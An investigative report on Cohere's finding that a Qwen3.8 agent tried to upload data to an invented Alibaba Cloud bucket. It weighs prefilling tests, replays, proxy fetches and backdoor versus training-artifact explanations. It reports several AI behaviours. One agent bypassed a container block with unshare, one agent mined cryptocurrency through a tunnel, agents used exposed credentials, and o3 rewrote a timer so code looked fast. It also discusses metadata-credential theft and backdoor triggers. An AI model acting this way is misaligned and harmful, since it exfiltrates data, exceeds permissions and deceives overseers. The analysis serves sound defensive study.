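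The list has to be specific. A company that keeps its own files on Alibaba Cloud should approve only its own bucket, because approving the whole provider would let through uploads to any stranger's bucket there. The same restriction has to cover DNS, because a program can hide data in the names it looks up, even when the gateway blocks its web requests. On rented cloud servers, the company should also block the internal address that hands out temporary access keys. Requests to that address never leave the provider's network, so a filter on internet traffic alone would miss them.

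## What do the tests that started the command for the model show?

Cohere reported less than one upload attempt per 100,000 calls, so collecting ten would take at least a million calls. Cohere's researchers used a shortcut called prefilling, in which they supplied the beginning of a command and let Qwen3.8-Flash-Next finish it. Two security companies later ran similar tests.

When a test starts the command for them, Qwen3.8 models sometimes direct it to an Alibaba address, which two older Qwen models never did in the same kind of test. These tests don't measure how often a model would start such a command by itself, which is what a company running the model most needs to know.

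### How prefilling works

Because a language model continues from whatever text it has so far, the software that runs it can insert words into its output, and the model will carry on from them much as if it had written them. A test based on this has four steps:

1. The tester takes the record of an earlier run and cuts it off at a chosen point, for instance halfway through a command.
2. The tester gives the model everything up to the cut, formatted as the model's own unfinished output.
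3. The model writes the rest of the command, which nobody has to execute.
4. The tester goes back to the same cut several hundred times and counts how often each ending occurs.

Cohere released the token IDs, so an outsider can cut the text exactly where one of the model's own tokens ended. A cut in the middle of a token gives the model a fragment it would not normally produce, which can distort what comes next.

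Some models can detect text in their output that they didn't generate, and may then continue it differently. This is less of a concern here because Qwen3.8-Flash-Next generated most of the text itself.

The larger limitation is that the test supplies the beginning of the command. It can show how the model finishes the command, but it can't show the more important thing, which is how often the model would start one on its own.

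### Why the percentages are not rates of uploading

The chance that a run ends in an upload to a particular place is the product of two other chances:

chance of an upload to that place = chance of starting an upload command × chance of that place, once the command has started

Prefilling measures only the second factor, the share of upload commands that go to an Alibaba address. As an invented example, suppose model A starts an upload command in 1 of every 50,000 runs and 20 percent of those commands go to an Alibaba address, so it uploads to Alibaba once in 250,000 runs. Model B starts an upload command in 1 of every 100 runs and 1 percent of those go to Alibaba, so it uploads there once in 10,000 runs.

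A prefilling test would find Alibaba addresses in 20 percent of model A's completions and 1 percent of model B's. Model A would look 20 times worse, even though model B uploads to Alibaba 25 times as often without prefilling.

A real model can also start a command in many ways, each with its own chance of leading to a given address. A full calculation would multiply the probability of each start by that chance and add up the results, but a prefilling test usually examines only one or a few starts.

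Cohere may already have the missing factor in its logs, which should show how many of its 100,000 or more calls contained a network command that the model started unaided, and each command's destination. Outsiders would learn more about the risk from those counts than from another round of prefilling.

### The cloud metadata address

In its first test, Cohere gave the model the beginning of its own trace and an unfinished command for Bash, the usual Linux command line. Cornelißen writes that the model continued the line hundreds of times at each step. Constantin reports that 23 to 36 percent of the completions used the address 169.254.169.254.

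On a server rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, this address leads to an internal service that provides information about the server, including its name, region and network settings. The service also issues temporary access keys, which programs on the server use to open storage or databases in the customer's account. Programmers therefore don't have to store passwords on the machine, but an intruder who can send a request from the server may be able to get the keys. In 2019 an intruder got keys this way from a server at the American bank Capital One and copied records on about 106 million people.

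Cohere therefore interpreted the completions as an attempt to steal credentials, though it said its sandbox had no live ones to return. Security staff would interpret such a request from an unfamiliar program the same way, particularly if the program had just surveyed the machine.

However, the address alone doesn't show that the model was requesting keys, because only some of the service's paths return them. The blog int8 later had four models from different developers complete curl addresses, and of the 226 completions that named the metadata address, only four included the path to the keys. A plain request would also fail on many servers, since Google and Microsoft require an extra line in the request and Amazon's newer version requires a token.

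A language model could also write this address for an ordinary reason, since the address appears often in guides to cloud security. Many of these guides describe an intruder who lists files, checks the available tools, reads the network settings and then queries the metadata service. Cohere's prefilled text came from a run that had already completed the first three steps, so a model trained on many such guides could easily add the fourth.

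Alibaba Cloud's servers use the address 100.100.100.200 for this service. If the model had learned this step by practising on Alibaba's machines, we would expect it to use that address. It wrote a different one, which suggests that it learned the step from public text about cloud servers, most of which covers American providers. This doesn't rule out a backdoor, because a saboteur who wanted keys from Western companies would also choose the American address. To steal the keys, the model would also need to run a command that sent them out of the cloud provider's network.

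### The save-to-disk flag

Cohere then extended the unfinished command with the flag that makes curl save a download to disk. The share of completions containing a web address rose from 4 to 92 percent, according to Constantin. The share naming a host on Cohere's watchlist rose from 0.5 to 23 percent.

The first increase mostly reflects how curl works. Without the flag, a command that mentions curl may not need an address, for example if it only checks which version is installed. With the flag, the command is useless without an address to download from, so almost any competent coding model would write one.

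That also accounts for most of the second increase, the 46-fold rise in watchlist hosts (from 0.5 to 23). After Cohere added the flag, the number of web addresses of any kind rose 23-fold, from 4 to 92, and the watchlist's share of them doubled, from about one in eight to one in four.

Even the doubling may be due to chance. Cohere sampled hundreds of completions. If it sampled 400, for example, only 16 of the earlier completions contained a web address, and 2 of those addresses were on the watchlist. With so few addresses, the true share on the watchlist could easily have been one in four from the start.

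(The 4 percent is also hard to square with the first test, where 23 to 36 percent of completions went to the metadata address. Cohere must have started from a different cut or left the metadata address out of its count of web addresses.)

Although nobody had told the model where to download from, a quarter of its addresses were on watchlist hosts. The most common host was an Alibaba file proxy, a server that fetches a file from elsewhere on the internet and passes it on. This report uses "proxy fetch" to mean requesting a page through an invented address on an Alibaba Cloud host. A proxy fetch requests data, whereas the upload attempt would have sent data out. Cohere was looking for the cause of a rare upload attempt but mostly found proxy fetches, which also involve Alibaba's cloud.

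In another of Cohere's tests, which didn't involve outside addresses, the model was working offline and tried to create a RAM disk (memory that acts as a disk) without the administrator rights this requires. When the container blocked this, the model used the Linux command unshare, which can give a program administrator rights inside a small private environment but not over the whole machine. Cornelißen advises companies to switch this feature off for agents. The test shows that the model will look for a way around a block, which is a good reason to restrict it. It doesn't help explain why the model wrote an address in Beijing.

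### Did Cohere steer the model?

Critics thought Cohere might have produced these results itself. According to Cornelißen, they argued that giving the model a network command may itself steer it towards network addresses. Cohere replied that the original upload attempt had happened without such help.

The reply is correct about the upload attempt, which needs its own explanation whatever the later tests found. But the figures of 23, 36 and 92 percent all describe what the model writes after Cohere has begun a command for it, so quoting them as the rate at which Qwen "phones home" misreads them.

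An experiment in *Backdoor or Confused Agent?*, published by the security company Check Point on 29 October 2026, shows how sensitive such figures are. The text leading up to the upload included a check for installed programs, including curl and wget. Wes reports that when Check Point swapped those two names and let the model continue, the share of continuations containing a curl network command changed. The order of the names affects neither the task nor what the machine can do.

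Each percentage therefore applies only to the exact text the tester supplied. A tester who tried twenty slightly different beginnings could report a high or a low figure without inventing any data. Cohere's range of 23 to 36 percent is more informative than a single number, but it covers only the beginnings that Cohere chose. Wes notes that Check Point explicitly acknowledged the other limitation, that its experiments start after the model has entered a tool call. He suggests asking vendors who cite such results, "Where does the experiment start?"

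A stronger version of the steering objection would be that any model given the start of a network command writes addresses like these. Zenity, which sells security products for AI agents, tested something close to that. Within two weeks of Cohere's post, it had repeated the prefilling with various prompts and collected 93,000 completions. Qwen3.8-27B, a sibling of the model Cohere tested, wrote the Alibaba address in 253 of 31,000 completions, or about 0.8 percent. Two models from the earlier Qwen3.6 generation never wrote it.

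If those two models each produced half of the remaining 62,000 completions, then with 95 percent confidence the true rate for each is below about one in 10,000. Qwen3.8-27B therefore wrote the address at least 70 times as often, a gap that is hard to explain by chance. This calculation treats the completions as independent, but many of them shared a prompt, so the real margin is less certain.

The stronger objection therefore fails, at least within the Qwen family, because the Qwen3.6 models also received the start of a command and did not write the Alibaba address. Starting the command can reveal a tendency to write the address, but Qwen3.8-27B must already have had that tendency. Alibaba's models seem to have acquired it between Qwen3.6 and Qwen3.8.

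The result is less informative about the reason. New training environments for Qwen3.8 would produce this pattern, and so would poisoned examples added to its training data. But the result does make it less likely that somebody tampered with Qwen3.8-Flash-Next alone, since that would not explain the habit in its sibling.

Zenity's 0.8 percent and Cohere's 23 percent aren't comparable. Zenity tested a different model with different prompts and counted one address, while Cohere counted every host on a watchlist after adding a flag that practically requires an address.

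### Where the upload went when others replayed it

Check Point also replayed the upload command. It kept the recorded command up to the end of the test string, removed the destination, and had the model fill in a destination 64 times. Wes reports that the model produced 52 distinct hosts, including some that looked like local network addresses and some that were not valid addresses.

No single host can have appeared in more than 13 of the 64 completions, or 20 percent, because each of the other 51 hosts appeared at least once. A model trained to send files to one collection point should output that destination far more often, as the backdoored models in *SilentCall* did with theirs.

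Cornelißen had described a similar mixture two days before Check Point published. The 64 addresses generated with Cohere's material included Amazon and Microsoft hosts and placeholder names. Sending files to Alibaba's American competitors would serve no purpose in a backdoor designed to report to Alibaba.

The variety also suggests that the model may have made up "sanmaohe" as a plausible bucket name, as it seems to have done with names in the replays, and never memorised a bucket called that. This would fit the "NoSuchBucket" error that VentureBeat received.

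One argument for a collection point, despite this evidence, is that the 52 hosts may have fewer than 52 owners. At Alibaba Cloud the bucket's name is part of the host, so ten invented buckets there would count as ten hosts even though one company runs all the servers. The replay is therefore strong evidence against a single fixed bucket but weaker evidence against a general tendency to write Alibaba Cloud addresses. Such a tendency would be a poor way to collect files, however, because an upload to a bucket that nobody has created is not stored anywhere.

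The second defence is that the replays might have lacked the backdoor's trigger. This is possible, but the defence is weaker than it seems, because a language model responds only to the text it receives, so the trigger has to be somewhere in that text. Cohere's clean re-run counts against a trigger in the task. If the trigger was in what the model wrote before the upload, a replay that includes those words also includes the trigger, and the model should have kept returning to one address.

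A trigger that required both a detail of the task and a phrase in the model's reasoning could go undetected by both checks. Cohere's reproduction script leaves out the original task, so a replay based on it would lack the task part of such a trigger. Someone could test for one by replaying the complete conversation, including the task and the reasoning, up to the point where the address begins. If the model then named the Beijing bucket nearly every time, the case for a planted destination would be much stronger.

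### The missing comparison with other companies' models

Cohere published no prefilling results for other models either. The metadata address is the finding that most needs a comparison, because it appears in so much public text about security. If gpt-oss also wrote the address in 30 percent of completions from the same beginning, the finding would apply to AI agents in general, and companies should worry about it with any model. A rate of 1 percent for gpt-oss would make the credential-grab reading look more serious.

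For the watchlist hosts, a comparison would have to account for where each model comes from. It would prove little if an American model never wrote an Alibaba address. The comparison would need to test whether, with no source given, that model writes addresses on its own maker's cloud or another real storage service as often as Qwen wrote the watchlist hosts, or whether it uses a harmless placeholder such as example.com. The watchlist could also skew the result, because a list drawn up with Chinese providers in mind would miss a model that often writes Amazon addresses.

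Zenity's test answers part of this by comparing Qwen with older Qwen models, and the int8 comparison covers other developers' models but uses the older Qwen3.5. Neither compares Qwen3.8-Flash-Next with its competitors using Cohere's prefilled text. That experiment would take far less work than comparing unaided uploads. A few hundred short completions from each model would be enough to distinguish a 30 percent rate from a 1 percent rate, and the test wouldn't need a sandbox because no commands have to run.

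## Does the behaviour appear when the model acts on its own?

Qwen3.8 models contact invented Alibaba Cloud addresses even when no tester has started the command for them. Users had been reporting this since mid-September 2026, and the website sai.science reproduced it in a sandbox after Cohere's announcement. But the requests that users and sai.science saw were proxy fetches, in which the model asks for a web page. The upload attempt Cohere reported is the only known case of a Qwen3.8 model trying to upload something to Alibaba's cloud without that help.

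### How a proxy fetch differs from the upload attempt

A proxy fetch starts when an agent can't open a web page it needs, for instance because the site returns a 403 ("forbidden") error. The model then looks for another way to get the page, which is reasonable. People do the same when they look for a saved copy in the Internet Archive. But the Qwen3.8 models make up an address on an Alibaba Cloud host that appears nowhere in the task, and request the page from there. Since the address is made up, this request normally fails too.

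In the released trace, no page had failed to load before the model tried to upload what Cohere calls a "diagnostic file". The model wrote all four commands before it could see any of them fail.

A proxy fetch usually reveals little beyond the machine's internet address and the time of the request. It could reveal more, because the model can put any text in a web address, including a password. But when the newsletter Forum AI triggered 74 of these fetches in 512 runs, all the web addresses followed one template and none contained any part of the target page.

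The reply may be the bigger risk. If someone set up the host to answer, the agent would treat the answer as the page it had requested, and that page could contain instructions for the agent, which security researchers call prompt injection. An agent with a terminal might follow those instructions and upload real files, even if the original fetch looked harmless.

News coverage conflated the upload attempt with the proxy fetches. In a story on the upload attempt, Constantin quoted Nick Frosst's remark about Qwen models contacting servers in China. The remark fits the proxy fetches much better, because Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, found those fetches in its records of three different Qwen3.8 models.

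### What users had noticed

The early reports came from people running Qwen3.8 models as agents, many of them posting on r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum about running language models on your own machine. They repeatedly saw the models contact an Alibaba Cloud host that the task never mentioned. One thread calls this the model's "URL issue".

We can't estimate from these reports how often it happens. People post when they find something odd in their logs, and they rarely post about runs in which nothing happened. Many users also don't record outgoing requests, so they wouldn't notice an attempted upload.

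The reports are still good evidence that the fetches happen in ordinary use. Nobody had started a command for the model, so the main objection to Cohere's prefilling tests doesn't apply. The reports also began about six weeks before Cohere's post, so no news story had prompted users to search their logs for Chinese addresses.

The developer of a tool that blocks these requests checked where the address came from in 187 fetches produced under controlled conditions. It never came from anything earlier in the conversation, such as a web page or the output of a tool, so the model must have supplied it.

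Users found the behaviour hard to suppress. In one test that triggered it, a warning in the agent's standing instructions file did not prevent it. Users in one thread found that a blocklist stopped the requests but the model kept writing them, so anyone who counted only successful connections would have thought the problem was gone. A blocklist also covers only addresses that someone has already seen.

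One piece of agent software uses a broader rule. The agent may contact a remote host only if the host's name already appears in the user's messages, in a tool's output or in the file that states the goal. Text the model wrote doesn't count. This rule would have stopped both the fetches and the upload attempt, provided the software applied it to terminal commands and not just to the page-fetching tool. But the rule also allows subdomains of any permitted host, so if a conversation mentions Alibaba's storage domain, the agent can contact any bucket the model invents there.

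### The sandbox rerun

In its rerun, sai.science tested Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and its sibling Qwen3.8-27B as agents in a sandbox, for a total of 170 runs. It published the full record of every run, so readers can check its counts, unlike those from Cohere's 100,000 or more calls.

Flash-Next invented addresses in five of twenty runs, and Qwen3.8-27B did so in three of twenty. A few of the requests targeted the Alibaba host. None of the 170 runs contained an upload.

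Five in twenty is 25 percent, but with so few runs the 95 percent confidence interval is about 9 to 49 percent. For Qwen3.8-27B, three in twenty gives an interval of about 3 to 38 percent. The intervals overlap too much for the rerun to show that either model invents addresses more often.

These percentages cover invented addresses of any kind. Only a few of the requests went to the Alibaba host, so proxy fetches must have been less common than 25 or 15 percent. The figures also depend on the tasks. An agent that never needs a web page is unlikely to make up an address, so a company can't assume that a quarter of its own agents' runs would contain one.

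Even so, the rerun shows that both models invent addresses without help from the tester, and do so often enough for it to show up in twenty runs. The lack of uploads is a less clear result.

### How many runs it takes to see a rare event

Suppose each run has the same chance p of containing an upload, and the runs don't affect each other. The chance of seeing no upload in n runs is then:

(1 − p)ⁿ

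To find the highest rate that fits a clean result, we set this to 5 percent and solve for p. With 170 runs, p comes out just under 1.8 percent, or about one run in 57. If the true rate were higher than that, a clean result would have had less than a 5 percent chance of happening. (A quick way to get the same answer is to divide three by the number of runs.)

So we can say from the rerun, with 95 percent confidence, that uploads occur in fewer than about 1.8 percent of runs like these. Cohere's rate of one in 100,000 is far below that limit. For different upload rates, the table gives the chance of at least one upload in 170 runs and the number of runs needed for a 95 percent chance of seeing one.

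| True rate of uploads | Chance of at least one in 170 runs | Runs needed for a 95 percent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | over 99.9 percent | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 82 percent | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 16 percent | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.7 percent | about 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.17 percent | about 300,000 |

The clean result does little to distinguish a model that never uploads anything again from one that uploads once in 100,000 runs. Even at the once-in-100,000 rate, a rerun of this size would find no uploads 99.8 percent of the time. Someone who thought the two cases equally likely beforehand would move from 50 percent to about 50.04 percent in favour of "never again".

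The rerun counts against some kinds of backdoor. If Flash-Next had one as reliable as those in *SilentCall*, triggered by something as ordinary as access to a terminal, uploads should have appeared throughout the 170 runs. A backdoor with a rare trigger would not have shown up in the rerun, and neither would a rare accident.

#### Calls, runs and evaluations

The chance of seeing an upload also depends on what the rate of one in 100,000 refers to. Radar Digital's *Cohere reports Alibaba's Qwen AI attempted to send data* (2026) gives it as fewer than one in 100,000 evaluations, while other accounts give it per call or per turn. An agent usually makes many calls in a run. If a run contains 20 calls, for example, one upload per 100,000 calls means one per 5,000 runs. The chance of seeing an upload in 170 runs would then be about 3 percent, and a 95 percent chance would take about 15,000 runs,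 not 300,000.

Cohere probably meant the rate per call, and Radar Digital may just have shortened the wording. The rerun is far too small either way, but 15,000 runs is a much more realistic experiment than 300,000. At one minute per run, one copy of the model would need ten or eleven days for 15,000 runs and about seven months for 300,000.

#### Cheaper ways to look for an upload

If uploads happen only in tasks like the one about curl, and such tasks made up one in every thousand of Cohere's calls, the upload rate within those tasks would be about one in 100 calls. A few hundred runs of the curl task would then probably be enough to see an upload. Cohere's single clean re-run doesn't rule out this possibility. It therefore makes sense to spend a fixed budget on the original task before trying a wide mix of others.

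Another shortcut would use the token IDs that Cohere released. A tester could give the model the original task and its recorded reasoning up to the first command, then count how often it goes on to write an upload. Unlike in the prefilling tests, the model would have to start the command itself. The result wouldn't be the rate in normal use, because the model rarely produces that exact reasoning. But if the model wrote the upload in a tenth of the replays, we would know that the unusual step was in the reasoning. If it almost never did, the unusual step must have come later, when the model chose its commands.

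### Does one explanation cover both behaviours?

Most people who have measured the proxy fetches think they are a training artifact, and many people explain the upload attempt the same way. This assumes that the same thing in training caused both, which is plausible, but nobody has shown it.

Both behaviours occur in the same generation of models and involve the same company's cloud, and in both cases the model wrote an address that nobody had given it. Cohere's prefilling tests also connect them. When a tester gave the model the text that had led up to the upload and then started a download command, the model sometimes completed the command with an Alibaba file proxy.

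In Forum AI's runs, the fetches all followed one template, which the model seems to have memorised. But in Check Point's replays of the upload command, the destinations varied widely, so the model seems to make them up. If the upload were simply the fetch behaviour in reverse, we would expect it to use the same kind of address each time.

The fetch habit also doesn't explain why the model tried to upload anything. It only explains why the model would turn to Alibaba's cloud when a page won't open. To explain the upload attempt, we have to assume that the model also learned to send test strings to storage buckets, perhaps in other exercises from the same training. That assumption is modest, but the evidence for the fetches doesn't support it.

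If the upload attempt is a rare variant of the proxy fetch, uploads should be more common in runs where the model is already inventing addresses. The sai.science rerun contains only eight such runs. None included an upload, but that is compatible with an upload rate as high as 31 percent in such runs, so it is little evidence either way. Cohere's sandbox had no route to the internet, so every attempt to open an outside page failed, and such failures set off proxy fetches. Cohere could check its logs for proxy fetches in other runs of the curl task, which would make the link look stronger if they were there.

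Someone could also train the fetch habit out of a copy of the model and then repeat Check Point's replay of the upload command. If the copy also stopped writing Alibaba addresses in the replay, the two behaviours would probably share a cause. If it wrote them as often as before, the upload attempt would need a separate explanation.

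## How could ordinary training leave a model with this habit?

Most people who call the behaviour a training artifact explain it in roughly the same way. They think Alibaba trained Qwen3.8 to work as an agent on machines in its own cloud, where web pages and files came from Alibaba storage addresses, and the model kept writing such addresses after its release. This is a reconstruction, because Alibaba hasn't described the training. It explains the proxy fetches well, but explaining the upload attempt requires an extra assumption about what the model practised.

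### How practice turns into a habit

Developers usually train an agent in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. It then learns to imitate recorded examples of good work. In the final stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks in training environments. A program scores each attempt, and the training software adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

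Suppose a practice task asks a question the model can answer from a certain web page. The company runs tasks like this many thousands of times, and real websites tend to block that much traffic. Engineers might save copies of the pages and let the model fetch those instead. A company with its own cloud would naturally keep the copies there.

The model attempts the task several times. When the original page fails to load, some attempts give up, while others fetch the copy and answer correctly. A common training method compares each attempt with the others in its group:

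adjustment = (score − average score) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

If two of eight attempts score 1 and the other six score 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each successful attempt gets an adjustment of +1.73 and each failed one gets −0.58. The software makes the tokens in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed attempts less likely. It adjusts every token in an attempt, whether or not that token contributed to the score, so it reinforces the storage address along with the answer.

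A step that doesn't affect the outcome appears in both good and bad attempts, so its adjustments roughly cancel out over many tasks. Fetching the copy improves the outcome, so training strengthens that habit. When a page fails to load on a customer's machine months later, the model's input resembles the practice task. The model then writes the kind of address that worked in training, even though there is no copy at that address.

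To learn this habit from ordinary training, the model would have needed practice tasks in which sending something to storage tended to come with a good score. Perhaps it had to deliver finished work to a storage bucket and scored higher when it first tested the connection with a short string. Nobody has shown that Alibaba used such tasks.

This explanation also doesn't account for why the model would memorize an address it could presumably see and copy during practice, a gap its supporters rarely mention. The adjustment to a token shrinks as the model becomes more certain of it, so a model that copies reliably learns very little about the address itself. To store the address in its parameters, the model probably had to write it at least sometimes without having it in view. That could happen if the software trimmed the early part of a long conversation to save space, or if the examples in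 the imitation stage contained addresses without showing where they came from.

### Cases from other training runs

Alibaba trains agents on its own cloud, and at least one of them made network connections that nobody had asked for. In *Let It Flow*, a technical report from the end of 2025, an Alibaba team described how it trained an agent called ROME. Alibaba Cloud's firewall had raised alarms about traffic from the team's training servers. When the team matched the times of the alarms with its training logs, it found that the agent had opened a tunnel to an outside machine and used the servers' processors to mine cryptocurrency, although its tasks called for neither.

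ROME did this during training, and it connected to a machine outside Alibaba's cloud, so its behaviour was not an early version of the Qwen3.8 habit. But the case makes two parts of the reconstruction more believable, because an Alibaba training environment could reach the internet, and reinforcement learning there produced outgoing connections that the task did not require.

Tencent, another Chinese technology company, seems to run its agents in a similar way. *We found a Chinese fleet* (Eicher, Elasky et al., 2026) describes a large group of agents that tried to answer everyday questions about places in China using the map service Amap in late September and early October. The agents' code ran in a sandbox on Tencent's cloud, which looked like the infrastructure behind Tencent's own Hunyuan models. The agents worked around Amap's protections and used access credentials they found exposed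 on other sites. Most attempts failed, but some got the answer.

It isn't clear whether these runs were training. If they were, each correct answer the model got by using somebody else's credentials would have made it more likely to try that again, unless the scoring penalised doing so.

The best-documented case of a reward affecting a model's behaviour in situations it wasn't meant for is a harmless one from OpenAI. Starting with GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, the company's models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains that OpenAI had rewarded playful language in an optional "Nerdy" personality, and that the scoring happened to favour answers that mentioned these creatures. That personality produced only about 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's answers but two thirds of the mentions of goblins. The habit then spread to answers where users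 hadn't selected the personality.

The goblin habit is easier to explain than the attempted upload, because OpenAI's scoring directly favoured it. Still, the case shows that a model can carry a rewarded habit into situations its developers never intended, and that a whole generation of models can pick up an odd habit by accident.

### Could the addresses simply come from public text?

A model can learn an address from pretraining text, without encountering it in a training environment. Manuals, code and forum posts contain huge numbers of addresses, and a model will reproduce the common ones. Alibaba pretrained the earlier Qwen3 models on 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages, including code and synthetic data, according to the *Alibaba Transparency Report* from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models. That data probably included Alibaba Cloud's own manuals.

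A model can also repeat names from its training text in places where they make no sense. In 2025, Anthropic found that an early version of its model Claude Opus 4 sometimes mentioned "Jones Foods", a fictional company from one of Anthropic's experiments. Transcripts of the experiment had ended up in the model's training data. Some of the agents that Eicher and colleagues observed called themselves Claude, probably wrongly. A model can learn to do this from text that Claude wrote.

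int8's comparison of four models shows how strong this effect is for web addresses. Each model completed a curl address 100,000 times. One of them was Qwen3.5-9B, a small model from an earlier generation than the one Cohere tested.

Qwen3.5-9B named api.openai.com, the address where programs send requests to OpenAI's models, about as often as it named Alibaba Cloud. Nobody suspects OpenAI of planting its address in a Chinese model, because the address appears in thousands of public code examples, which are enough for a model to learn to name it. A model could have learned to name Alibaba's servers in the same way, without anyone arranging it.

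But the study also found a difference that public text doesn't easily explain. GLM-4-9B, from the Chinese company Z.ai, named Alibaba Cloud only a thirteenth as often as Qwen3.5-9B did. Z.ai and Alibaba can collect the same Chinese web pages, and Z.ai has no large cloud business of its own. Qwen's training data probably contained extra material about Alibaba Cloud, such as internal code or records from Alibaba's own machines.

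Some of the thirteenfold gap may reflect the models' ages, though. GLM-4-9B first came out in 2024, long before Qwen3.5, and training data changed a great deal in between. A current GLM model would make a better comparison.

The two American models in the study mostly wrote example.com. int8 couldn't tell whether their developers had filtered real addresses out of the pretraining text or had later taught the models to prefer placeholders. Alibaba could do either. Replacing real hosts in code samples with example.com before training would be an easy precaution, although it wouldn't stop a model from learning real addresses during practice.

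#### An old habit and a new one

int8's result seems to clash with Zenity's, since Zenity got no Alibaba address from two Qwen3.6 models, which are newer than Qwen3.5. The two tests counted different things. int8 counted completions that named Alibaba Cloud, whereas Zenity looked for the address from the Qwen3.8 reports.

Qwen models therefore probably have two separate habits. They have tended to name their maker's cloud since at least Qwen3.5, and with Qwen3.8 they began using a particular address when a page won't open.

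The upload attempt could belong to the older habit. Its destination had the standard format for bucket addresses in Alibaba Cloud's public manuals, so a model that had learned the format would only have to generate a bucket name. Tutorials for storage services often begin by uploading a small test file. If the attempt came from the older habit, it would be a very rare slip into tutorial text and would not require a special training environment.

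This version has the advantage of not assuming any unseen practice tasks, but it doesn't fit the context well. The model had been checking for installed programs and reading network settings, which is not how a storage tutorial usually starts. It could have combined a security guide with a storage manual, since models do mix patterns from different sources, but that is a guess too.

### What Vals AI found in its old records

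After Cohere's announcement, Vals AI searched its saved evaluation traces for the Alibaba domain. It found proxy fetches in three Qwen3.8 models and none in the Qwen3.7 models. The traces are unusually good evidence because Vals AI had not designed the evaluations to provoke this behaviour.

Zenity's comparison placed the change between Qwen3.6 and Qwen3.8. Vals AI narrows it to the step from 3.7 to 3.8, provided that the older models encountered enough blocked pages for the habit to show. A model that never needed a workaround would have had no reason to fetch a page through a proxy.

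The invented addresses also contained dates, which Vals AI said fell in the period when the Qwen3.8 models may have been going through reinforcement learning. Vals AI concluded that the fetches were a training artifact and not a sign of malicious intent.

#### Why an address would contain a date

The proxy fetches that Forum AI recorded all followed the template of a signed storage link, which lets someone without an account open one private file for a limited time. The owner's software uses a secret key to compute a signature from the file's name and an expiry time, then attaches it to the address. When a request arrives, the storage service checks the signature and the time, and refuses the request if either is wrong.

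Signed links would be practical in a training environment. Engineers have to get files to a machine where a model can run any command, and leaving a permanent cloud password there would be unsafe. A signed link gives the machine access to one file and then expires.

A model that saw thousands of these links would learn what they generally look like, including the dates, but it couldn't learn to make valid ones, because that requires the secret key. It would produce a convincing address that doesn't work, which is what the users found.

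The template also fits this story because the invented links in Forum AI's runs left out the address of the page to fetch. A request to a real proxy normally includes that address, since the proxy needs it to find the page. A link to a saved copy often doesn't, because the storage system can give the copy any name. The model seems to have learned what the links looked like without learning how they worked.

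The model did learn other workarounds properly. In 47 of Forum AI's 512 runs, it sent the page's full address to r.jina.ai, a public service that fetches web pages for agents. Training that rewarded agents for getting past blocked pages could have produced both habits.

#### How much the dates prove

The dates in the addresses are probably the most specific evidence that the habit came from a training environment, but they depend on a timetable that outsiders have had to guess. If the dates are later than the model's knowledge cutoff (the date at which its pretraining text ends), the links can't have come from pretraining. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, an article on a DeepLearning.AI site about two of the Qwen3.8 models, lists the cutoff as undisclosed, along with the training data and methods, so nobody outside Alibaba can be sure whether the dates are later.

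The model might also have made the dates up. Language models often fill a date field with something recent, so the dates could reflect the model's estimate of the current date. A tester could easily check this by telling the model that it is 2028 and provoking more proxy fetches. If the dates in the addresses moved to 2028, the model would be inventing them, but if they still matched the ones Vals AI found, it would almost certainly have memorised them.

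### Is this reward hacking?

Reward hacking is a narrower problem than messy training environments, because it depends on a flaw in the scoring. In March 2025, OpenAI researchers described a model that was practising programming tasks and learned to make a program quit before the tests ran, which the environment counted as a pass. Later that year METR, a group that evaluates AI models, asked OpenAI's o3 to make a program faster, and o3 rewrote the timer so that the program appeared fast.

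The model could have learned the storage habit even if the scoring had no flaw. If Alibaba's engineers saved pages to a bucket for the model to use, fetching them was the intended way to do the task. The mistake would be that the training environment differed from the outside world, so the model learned something that was true only in training.

Reward hacking could still have contributed to the upload attempt. If a training environment required the model to deliver a report to a bucket, and the scoring program checked only that something arrived, a placeholder would earn as much reward as the report. The model would then learn to send a placeholder and check the response code, as the command in Cohere's trace did. This match is weak evidence of reward hacking, because a programmer testing a connection would write the same command.

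Uploading a file could not have raised the model's score in Cohere's exercise, because the task was to write a rule. If the command began as a reward hack, the model must have learned it elsewhere and repeated it in this exercise.

The reward hacks that Ivan Zhang said Cohere had seen in its own models are problems of this kind. Together with the published cases from OpenAI and Alibaba, they make it hard to argue that an agent behaves strangely only if someone has sabotaged it. But in the remarks that Bot Mutiny quotes, Zhang doesn't mention a Cohere model that learned the addresses of the machines it trained on. An example of that from any company would support the artifact explanation more than further examples of models cheating on tests.

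### What would separate an accident from a plan?

The change between Qwen3.7 and Qwen3.8 shows that something in Alibaba's training was different but, like Zenity's comparison, it is consistent with both poisoned examples and new training environments. The dates don't distinguish between these explanations either, because a saboteur who worked on the reinforcement learning stage would have left traces from the same weeks as an honest engineer.

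The link's expiry date and signature are more informative, because a system for delivering files to training machines needs them and a saboteur does not. A saboteur who wanted the model to contact a server would do better with a short, permanent address that always responds than with a link that expires and that the model can't validly produce.

The timing of the fetches also suggests an accident. They occur when a page won't load, which is when a workaround would have helped the model during training. Someone planting a backdoor might have chosen the same moment, because a strange request looks less suspicious during troubleshooting, but the habit was far too common to stay hidden. When Forum AI blocked a page, the model made a proxy fetch in about one run in seven, and ordinary users noticed the behaviour about three weeks after Flash-Next came out.

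The model's output can't rule out a backdoor that a saboteur made to look like a leftover from training. But the saboteur would have gone to this trouble for requests that reveal little more than a machine's internet address.

All of this concerns the proxy fetches, for which there are hundreds of examples. It applies to the upload attempt only to the extent that the two share a cause. If the upload came from the older habit of naming Alibaba Cloud, int8's finding about OpenAI's address is more relevant, because it shows that a model can name a company's servers without any plan behind it.

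### What Alibaba's records could show

In an assessment based on Qwen3, Stanford CRFM gave Alibaba zero for disclosing how it acquires training data. But Alibaba almost certainly has records that would settle much of this question. The ROME team could match a firewall alarm to an individual training run, so at least some Alibaba teams keep detailed logs.

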